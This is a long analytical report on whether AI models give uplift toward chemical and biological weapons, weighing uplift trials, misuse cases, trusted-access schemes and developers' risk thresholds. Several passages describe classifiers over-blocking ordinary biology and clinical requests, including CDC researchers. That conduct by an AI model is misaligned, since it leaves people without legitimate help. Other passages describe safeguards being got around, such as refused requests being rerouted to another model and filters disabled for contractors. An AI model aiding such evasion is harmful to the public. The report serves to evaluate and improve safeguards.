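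Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely for novices using models from mid-2025.

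The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial, and its members would benefit from a finding of no uplift. But the researchers registered their main measure before they started and graded the samples blind, which made it hard for a sponsor to influence the outcome.

### Trials that stay on paper or on a screen

Models helped novices much more when the work didn't involve a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with several models.

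The paper describes novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. Novices with models still got most answers wrong, but so did specialists, because the questions were hard. On one virology test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without AI scored 22%.

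On one long virology problem, the models gave no advantage. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and people without models scored 58%, while those with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to find the right source, which is where a model would have helped. That explanation is tentative, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. If it is right, a good part of a model's value lies in finding and sorting public information. This would support both those who say that the facts are already public and those who answer that finding them is a real obstacle.

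The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This figure isn't a bypass rate, and it can't support the paper's conclusion that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. It comes from an automated analysis of what participants had written, which found "no indication of difficulty" for 89.6% of them. That total would include anyone who never met a safeguard, or who met one and didn't mention it. Many of the questions may have been ones that developers were happy for their models to answer. The number of people behind the percentage is also unclear, because 89.6% fits 69 out of 77 but the paper describes only 57 participants.

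In another written task, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. The Institute doesn't give the success rates, so the absolute gain is unclear. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have, and if half had succeeded, about 82% would have.

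The Institute also asks models for advice on experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts scored 44% on its biology questions, and the best models score a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models first beat experts on questions that include photographs, which could matter to a novice who doesn't know how to describe the problem. But the models answered these questions on their own, so their scores measure only the quality of the advice. A novice would still have to ask for it, understand it and carry it out.

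The Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when using a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group. Keen participants would probably ask more questions and work harder, so the link may have little to do with the model's advice. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell task and didn't find it.

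### Amazon's trial of attack planning

The largest trial examined whether a model helps people plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model on 527 people. Most had taken a relevant college course, but none was an expert. Each wrote a plan, on paper only, for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

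Some participants had only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. A third group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Specialists graded every plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

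Amazon defined "material uplift" as a rise in the average score of at least a tenth of the scale, on at least one measure of a plan's quality, that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. The model met the criterion for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then strengthened its safeguards, and a repeat test found no uplift above the limit.

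The negative results are more credible because the same method did detect an effect in one field. But a model that was useless to people who already had a plan would fail this criterion even if it was very useful to people starting from nothing. The non-scientific parts of the chemical plans did improve when people revised them with the model. Amazon was also judging its own product by a limit it had helped set, and the specialists' grades are predictions, since nobody carried out a plan.

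Specialists rated the model's guidance as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans written with its help and 19% of the biological ones, but neither set of plans was materially better than those people wrote with a search engine. An expert who reviews a chatbot transcript for a journalist can therefore be right that an answer is expert-level and still not know whether it would help anyone.

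### Why the results differ

According to Gupta and colleagues, an earlier RAND experiment compared attack plans from 15 teams using models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another earlier experiment, a pilot in which beginners attempted a common procedure with or without ChatGPT o1, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

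| Trial | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's early trial | Attack plans on paper | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer-based biology problems, up to 13 hours | 57 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Writing laboratory instructions | Not published | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible set |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 153 | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
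| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans on paper, over one or two days | 527 | No material uplift for chemical or biological weapons |

The age of the models probably explains why RAND found no effect in 2023. It can't explain why the laboratory and computer-based trials had different results, because participants in both used much the same models from 2025. The difference in tasks is a better explanation, because a model can supply most of what a person needs to answer an exam question, but in a laboratory they still have to do the work, wait for the outcome and recognise a mistake.

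However, the results of some paper-based trials conflict. Amazon's trial found no material uplift for biology, while those by the Institute and by Zhang and colleagues found large gains. Amazon's model may have been weaker at biology than the best ones on the market. Improvement may also be easier to detect on questions with a right answer than in long plans, which can contain a good section and still fail overall. Most of Amazon's participants had studied some relevant science, so they may have needed less help. Nothing published so far shows which of these mattered most.

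More time could either reduce or increase a model's measured advantage. Participants in the laboratory trial had up to 156 hours, many times more than those in the other studies. Extra time should reduce the advantage, because a patient person with a search engine may eventually find what a model offers in a minute. But participants who got further with a model's help might have finished if they had been given another eight weeks, and an attacker could have years.

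All of these trials probably understate what a skilled user could get from a model today. Models have become better at practical virology since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so more skilled users could have done better with those same models.

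### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The laboratory trial is also the best evidence so far on tacit knowledge, and its results don't fully fit either side's view. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, expects that written advice won't be enough for a beginner, while Brent and McKelvey of RAND think models can already put into words much of what a beginner needs.

More than nine in ten of the novices got stuck, with or without a model, even though they had a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would first have to obtain. The models they used were also newer than the three from 2024 that Brent and McKelvey tested, which makes it harder to accept their conclusion that models can already guide motivated users to a biological weapon. Brent and McKelvey could fairly answer that paid students are not the motivated users they had in mind and that eight weeks is a short time, but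 they still need evidence that a determined beginner would finish.

However, the novices didn't always get stuck where the theory predicts. Specialists had expected the cell task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and video can convey some of what a written protocol leaves out.

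Assembling DNA went worse than expected, partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Novices who relied on the models requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad. But a more accurate model would give less bad advice, so beginners would have less need to judge it. This part of the barrier could therefore fall as models improve, even if novices' manual skill does not.

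Automation might also remove some of the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. The test covered one procedure in a laboratory that already owned the robot, and most would-be attackers don't have one. Still, it shows that tacit knowledge is not a fixed obstacle, because a task that takes practice by hand may need only correct instructions on a machine.

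None of these trials tested trained biologists, who worry some specialists more than novices do. A biologist may lack knowledge from a neighbouring field, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI could fill such gaps. This might help a biologist much more than a novice, or it might help only a little because the biologist could read the literature instead. There is even less evidence on chemical weapons, which only one of these trials, Amazon's, covered.

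### What real users have asked for

The danger to the public depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much a model helps each of them. Suppose that 100 people a year attempted an attack and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success. A model that multiplied that chance by 1.4 would raise the expected number of successful attacks from one a century to 1.4. If the model also doubled the number of people who tried, the expected number would be 2.8. These figures are invented, but people with models in the laboratory trial were more likely to start a task.

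*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that relied on current and former employees of the leading AI companies, along with policy advisers and weapons researchers. The hundreds of people in the report seem to have been ordinary users, not testers, and OpenAI said that most of them had asked about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and OpenAI banned the users.

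The reviewers' finding concerns the accuracy of the answers. The published accounts don't indicate that the reviewers compared them with what the same people could have found in a book or through a search engine, so we can't infer uplift from the finding. Poisoning one person is also far easier than attacking a crowd, so a count that combines the two is weak evidence about mass-casualty weapons.

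It is also unclear how many users received accurate answers, how many had to bypass a safeguard to get them, and whether anyone tried to act on them. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder reports that they continued afterward, so nobody can calculate a rate from "hundreds". OpenAI banned these users without telling the authorities, so the police probably never investigated what the users did next. A few investigations would have revealed more about the danger than any review of the transcripts.

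Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, and that most of the harmful help people have blamed on chatbots so far has been general advice and encouragement. One of his examples, from The New York Times, is an attack in which members of the extremist group Boko Haram reportedly used motorcycles they had modified with a chatbot's advice. He says a good book would probably have served them as well. The attack did not involve chemical or biological weapons, but it illustrates how someone can use AI in a successful attack that would have been possible without it.

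The five biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved researchers doing advanced work, some on dangerous viruses and some on toxins. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI developers. Anthropic did not accuse the researchers of intending harm.

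These cases may not include any attempted attacks, but they show that trained scientists, whom the trials left out, use chatbots for dual-use work, and that a developer may be unable to tell what the work is for. When Anthropic blocked one group's request, it found that the group was automatically sending refused requests to another company's model, so the block probably delayed the researchers very little, whatever their purpose.

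None of the biological cases involved Claude Fable 5 or Anthropic's other most capable models. Stronger safeguards on those models may have kept such users away or stopped them early. But Fable 5 was available for less than three of the eight months the publication covers, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. The company also says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, a claim it no longer makes about its current models. It says the safeguards on the 2025 models were meant mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons.

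The clearest record of people trying to build a weapon with a chatbot's help comes from another part of the same publication. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Software is the kind of work that models do best, and the group already had hardware and engineering experience, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a biology laboratory. But it is an example of the continuing technical support that Amodei fears, and the group found that support useful enough to keep asking for it.

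The record of actual attacks won't soon show whether information from AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, because biological attacks have averaged fewer than one a year since 1970. If AI had doubled the rate in 2025, it could take many years to distinguish the change from chance.

### What would settle the question

A new laboratory trial could answer much of this if it used current models and compared three groups: one with only internet access, one that also had a finished product with every safeguard running, and one that had the same model with its safeguards off. The difference in results between the internet-only group and the group without safeguards would measure how much the model helps. Comparing the two groups that had the model would then show how much of that help the safeguards block, and therefore how much an attacker would gain from a complete bypass.

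A new trial would have to be larger or longer than Active Site's. If about 7% of the internet group finished again, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Giving participants six months might be cheaper, because more of them would finish. The researchers should also run the trial with trained biologists from neighbouring fields. If unrestricted models gave them no measurable advantage, the case that bypasses are seldom dangerous would be much stronger. If they finished twice as often with the models, a bypass that yielded only a few answers could be serious.

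Developers could improve the evidence from real use by having outside specialists review a sample of banned users, judge whether the answers they received went beyond what a competent search would have found in a day, and publish the proportion. They could also tell the police about the most worrying cases and later report, without names, how many of those users had obtained materials or equipment. That count matters because ten users who had started buying supplies would be much more alarming than a few hundred who had only asked questions.

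## What strict safeguards cost biologists, doctors and chemists

Most people who ask a chatbot about viruses or toxins are students, patients, doctors or scientists with ordinary reasons. Any safeguard that stops an attacker will also stop some of these users. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one.

### Why a filter that misses less blocks more harmless work

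A classifier in effect scores how dangerous each request looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a cut-off chosen by the developer. Some harmless requests score as high as dangerous ones, because growing a virus to make a vaccine looks much like growing it to make a weapon. If the developer lowers the cut-off, the system blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones.

Suppose people ask a million biology questions and ten of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block about ten malicious questions and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked questions is malicious. The table compares this classifier with looser and stricter settings. All the numbers are invented.

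| Setting | Malicious questions caught, of 10 | Harmless questions blocked | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9 | 1,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| Middle (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Strict (catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9.99 | 50,000 | About 1 in 5,000 |

Tightening safeguards from loose to middle blocks 10,000 more harmless questions for each extra malicious one caught, and tightening them from middle to strict blocks about 440,000 more for each.

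A filter can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. If each wrong flag wastes ten minutes, 10,000 of them waste about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. That is little time to lose if the filter prevents a pandemic, but a lot if it only blocks ten questions whose answers are in any textbook. How much caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the blocked answers would have helped an attacker.

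Wrong flags also fall mostly on people whose work resembles weapons research, so an average across all users is a poor guide to what biologists experience. Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all biology questions, so a virologist would have triggered them in close to 100% of sessions. The 0.05% refusal rate from Anthropic's January trial has the same problem. If one request in a hundred concerned biology and all the refusals were of those requests, the refusal rate for biology requests would have been 5%.

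### Fable 5's first two months

Anthropic at first considered models of Fable 5's class too disruptive for any existing safeguards, and let only a handful of organisations use them. It released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later, on June 9, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the system sent biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8.

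Anthropic later explained that its tests had shown Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon. The company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to distinguish such a person from ordinary biologists, and building one first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It chose a crude filter so that everyone else could start using Fable 5 immediately.

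Biologists could still use the older model, so they were arguably no worse off than if Fable 5 had been delayed. But Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as far ahead of its rivals in drug discovery and scientific research. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would redirect questions about biological and chemical research.

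The blocking became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, and one observer said Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. Such interruptions are more likely in longer jobs. If a job has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one interruption is about 63%.

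These complaints show that the problem began before Fable 5, but not how often it occurred, because people rarely post about questions that went through. In May 2026, a forum user named pell complained in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat after a general question about developing a vaccine against hantavirus, which rodents carry. According to the on-screen notice, the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". The notice also included the option to use an older model instead.

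A more serious case may have involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In July, The Next Web, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote that Claude had blocked CDC researchers during a hantavirus outbreak. The claim needs some caution because it is second-hand and the same article misapplied Cisco's 88% figure, but the forum complaint makes it plausible. If it is accurate, the safeguards hindered people whose job is to stop outbreaks, when delay could have led to deaths. The harm would depend on what the researchers had asked and whether another model answered them.

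### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, describing harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

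The change most helped patients, students and doctors, who could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology. Health professionals could also get more support with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Chemists who design drugs or study poisons therefore still couldn't use it for that work, and Anthropic mentioned no change to the separate chemistry classifiers in the announcement.

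Revising the filter took about two months from launch, including the part of June when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic would have had to delay Fable 5 by roughly that long to launch it with the better filter.

### Whether the looser filter still stops dangerous requests

Anthropic has published little on this. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but did not say what share of dangerous requests the old and new versions catch. "Generally" could mean 90% or 99%, and a classifier that catches 90% lets through ten times as many dangerous requests as one that catches 99%. Anthropic also said that classifiers must resist bypasses, but did not report how well the new one resisted them.

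The 85% figure can't fill this gap, because malicious requests are so rare that missing every one of them would barely change the total number of flags. In the invented example, the middle setting flags about 10,010 questions, of which only ten are malicious. A revision that cut the total by 85% would leave about 1,500 flags, and those could include all ten malicious questions or none of them.

Still, there are good reasons to think that the new classifier is better as well as looser. Anthropic retrained it on more detailed rules rather than only raising the cut-off, which can reduce both the harmless requests it blocks and the dangerous ones it misses. Much of what it newly allows, such as help with reading a blood test, is far from anything dangerous and had been blocked as part of a safety margin of probably harmless requests. The greater risk is that an attacker could now disguise a dangerous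 request as one of the newly permitted clinical or educational ones. Only tests by people trying to do that would show how often it works.

Anthropic could publish an overall catch rate without helping attackers much, because a single percentage wouldn't reveal which subjects the classifier handles badly.

### What scientists lose when a weaker model answers

A diverted request usually still gets an answer, so the effect on a scientist's work depends on how much worse the weaker model is. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for Mythos 5.2, the version offered to vetted users, and Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

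That gap is small, but an average over a whole test can hide complete failure on the few tasks that trigger the safeguards. For protein design, where the safeguards matter more, Anthropic lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2. The less capable Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer who had to use Opus would therefore lose little on this test, if Opus's own safeguards allowed the work.

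This is a problem for the policy of diverting requests, because a weaker model that is nearly as good for scientists may also be nearly as useful to an attacker. A much weaker model would give more protection but hinder scientists more. Protein design is only one skill, and the gap between the models could be wider on the tasks that matter for weapons. Anthropic says that Opus 5 could not help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could, but it doesn't say how large the difference is.

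### How trusted access works

A classifier that uses only the text of a request can't tell a CDC virologist from an impostor, so developers offer trusted access to users they have vetted. The earlier arithmetic supports this approach. If vetting cut malicious questions from ten in a million to one in a million, only about one in 10,000 flags at the middle setting would be correct, and the developer would have a much stronger case for loosening that setting.

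Professionals accepted into Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. The program came well after Fable 5. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described an access programme for scientists as a priority the company had yet to launch. Later that month, *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) reported that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was building with the US government, while other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus-class models. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

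OpenAI's equivalent admits institutions rather than individuals. This shifts some of the work of supervising users to the institution, which probably knows its staff better than OpenAI could.

Vetted users give up some privacy in return. Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may deter drug companies that want to protect unpublished compounds. It is developing a system that would run its misuse monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep them for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

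### Where trusted access can fail

Someone who gets in with false credentials or a stolen account faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user. A scheme that admits fewer attackers can therefore still be dangerous if it gives each of them much more help. Reviewing an institution's security should make stolen accounts less common, but an employee could still misuse a genuine one.

Genuine credentials don't show what someone plans to do. The scientists in the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September had got around its regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. They might well have passed a check on qualifications alone. Developers would also have to examine the proposed work and keep monitoring users after approval, so monitoring is hard to give up even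 though it puts some companies off.

With fewer safeguards, more depends on the developer's judgement of how dangerous the model itself is. *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises how Anthropic made that judgement for Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that it offered only to vetted organisations. Anthropic let outsiders examine a near-final version for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review calls for one, partly because Anthropic had relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its conclusion.

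Access is also likely to be unequal. Small laboratories, independent researchers and universities in poor countries may lack the lawyers and biosafety officers that large drug companies can use to complete an application. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists around the world free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year, but the offer doesn't unlock restricted biology information.

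Anthropic's own researchers used Mythos and Opus models together for the protein design and analytical chemistry results that the company published in August, when most outsiders still could not use its most capable model for life science research. Anthropic says this work is part of a larger effort to speed up drug development. The company therefore decides which scientists may use its best model while doing some of the same kind of research itself. Nothing suggests that it has abused this position, but rejected applicants would have more reason to trust the process if someone outside the company could review their cases.

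### What would settle the question

To show whether its August revision made Fable 5 less safe, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests and publish both catch rates. It couldn't get these rates from ordinary traffic, because reviewers would have to search hundreds of thousands of unflagged questions for the few malicious ones the classifier had missed. Outside biologists would have to write the test requests, including some disguised as clinical or educational questions. If both versions caught 99%, the stricter old filter had been blocking harmless work without catching more dangerous requests. If the rate had fallen to 90%, Anthropic would have to justify the change by its benefit to patients and students.

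To measure how much strict safeguards hinder science, researchers could give similar projects to teams of biologists and chemists, some using Fable and others using Mythos, and compare how long the teams took and how good their results were. Strict safeguards would be easy to defend if the difference were only a few days on a year-long project, but wider trusted access would be urgent if it were months.

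Both companies could also report how many people or institutions apply for trusted access, how many they accept, how long decisions take, and how often they later remove someone for misuse. Figures by country and type of institution would show whether small laboratories and poorer countries are left out.

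## How developers treat bypasses under their own risk thresholds

The largest AI developers write their own safety policies, which determine how strict their safeguards must be. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A bypass can show that a company overestimated its safeguards, but the policies seldom specify how serious a bypass must be before the company has to delay a release or withdraw a model.

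### The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Critical: an expert could use the model to "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model could produce a biological threat through connected equipment without human help |
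| Google DeepMind | The model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift" that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | None in METR's comparison |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. Google's wording is as METR quoted it in December.

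Anthropic and OpenAI set similar lower thresholds, since both consider a person with some technical training and a type of weapon that already exists. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A new OpenAI model can therefore reach the High threshold even if a rival's chatbot already offers the same help. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which leaves more room to argue that a model adds little because other models offer the same help. xAI relies more than most developers on numerical test scores.

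Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates but, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon. The weapon would have to be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

### Where a bypass enters

Testers first measure what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. If the model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards, and senior staff then judge whether these are good enough for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations.

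A bypass normally does not change a model's ability rating, because someone who gets past the filters reaches the same model that the testers have already examined. It does count against the company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient. If "risk level" means ability, the company can therefore consistently say that a bypass has not changed the model's risk level, even though the public is less safe than the company had thought.

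However, if a bypass reveals an ability that the testers had missed, the model's rating should change too. Microsoft's policy also mixes what a model can do with whether it will respond, since a model can receive the lowest rating by not responding to questions about weapons. A bypass that made such a model respond could undo that rating.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical or biological weapons.

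One of Anthropic's trials shows how close the decision was. Participants had two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, or 70%. The result was below that, but the margin of error was 13 percentage points, so the true figure could have been above the threshold. Every plan also contained critical failures. Participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and Anthropic released that model with ordinary protections.

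OpenAI reasoned the same way in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High. Both companies put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. In February 2026 Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether its best models met the lower threshold, but it no longer needed to resolve this because the protections were already in place.

### The higher threshold in 2026

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. The harder decisions now concern the higher threshold, which Anthropic rewrote on May 26, 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

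Anthropic's old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. A model now has to be able to stand in for rare experts, which is harder. The Next Web drew attention to this change, but Anthropic also made the threshold easier to meet by lowering the required potential damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

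In June Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This finding is close to the wording of the old threshold, although the model might still have fallen short of the old requirement on damage. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the threat better. That may well be true, but Anthropic should expect suspicion because it made the change two weeks before launching a model that comes near the threshold.

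Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams worked with the model on demanding research exercises, and graders estimated that they would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

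Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points to the company's dependence on tests with human participants. The newest automated test it found for this threshold dated from May. Trials with people are more realistic, but they take time to organise, and Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November.

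The burden of proof seems to have shifted since 2025. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards that year because it couldn't rule out that the lower risk threshold had been crossed. In 2026 it judged that the higher one had not been crossed, though it admitted to doubts. OpenAI kept to the earlier approach in cybersecurity this year, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a new model.

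Anthropic gave Fable 5 broader biology safeguards than its formal judgment required. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues from this case that companies make many real decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes intermediate levels to guide those decisions.

The formal judgment still matters for bypasses because the two thresholds set different standards. At the lower threshold, Anthropic's policy addresses individuals and fairly small teams. At the higher one, it recommends safeguards that even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" are unlikely to bypass reliably. A bypass that takes a specialist 30 hours to find might be tolerable under the first standard, but it would be hard to defend under the second, since a team with millions of dollars could hire the specialist.

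### What bypass would stop a release

Anthropic's policy comes closest to an answer. In it, the company recommends that every leading developer make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". Under that wording, a bypass that works only occasionally, or that the developer fixes within days, need not defeat the case. The policy sets no thresholds for the hours a bypass takes to find, its success rate or the days it keeps working.

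That standard is also only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but declines to guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It makes a narrower commitment to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it introduced. Outsiders could in principle check this against the first generation's published results, but a classifier could match those results and still fail against newer attacks.

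Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to be firmer. Under the version that took effect in May 2025, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company still commits to ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. The change therefore weakens the policy less in this field than in others, though the current version still names no bypass that would automatically stop a release.

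Anthropic gives a more concrete figure in its published reasoning about whether its safeguards are sufficient. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal bypass to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or up to 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic presents this as a forecast rather than a limit, and says it would consider burdensome remedies if such bypasses turned out to be far more common. As of February 2026, it knew of no such bypass that had become public since May 2025.

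The forecast covers only "publicly known" bypasses, meaning those someone could readily find through an internet search, so it leaves out any that circulate privately. Anthropic thinks an attacker is less likely to discover a bypass alone or buy one on the black market, partly because its testers have found few universal ones. It hires companies to search for such sales, but admits that finding nothing in private forums may only mean that the searchers couldn't get into them.

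Anthropic's case also has to cover users who don't need a bypass because they are exempt from its classifiers. In February it allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and also exempted a few hundred other users and US government users with security clearances. It had also given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards, because it hadn't found this useful enough. The February case therefore depended more on the classifiers than Anthropic's description of layered safeguards suggests, but Anthropic began keeping traffic for such reviews when it launched Fable 5 in June.

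Part of this case proved wrong in the contractor incident. Anthropic wrote in February that if its output classifiers stopped working and the model answered harmful requests, this would be somewhat worse than a universal bypass being available. It expected such failures to be rare. By then, its blocking classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic for about nine months. Around 50,000 people had access, many through vendors whose screening would not have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker.

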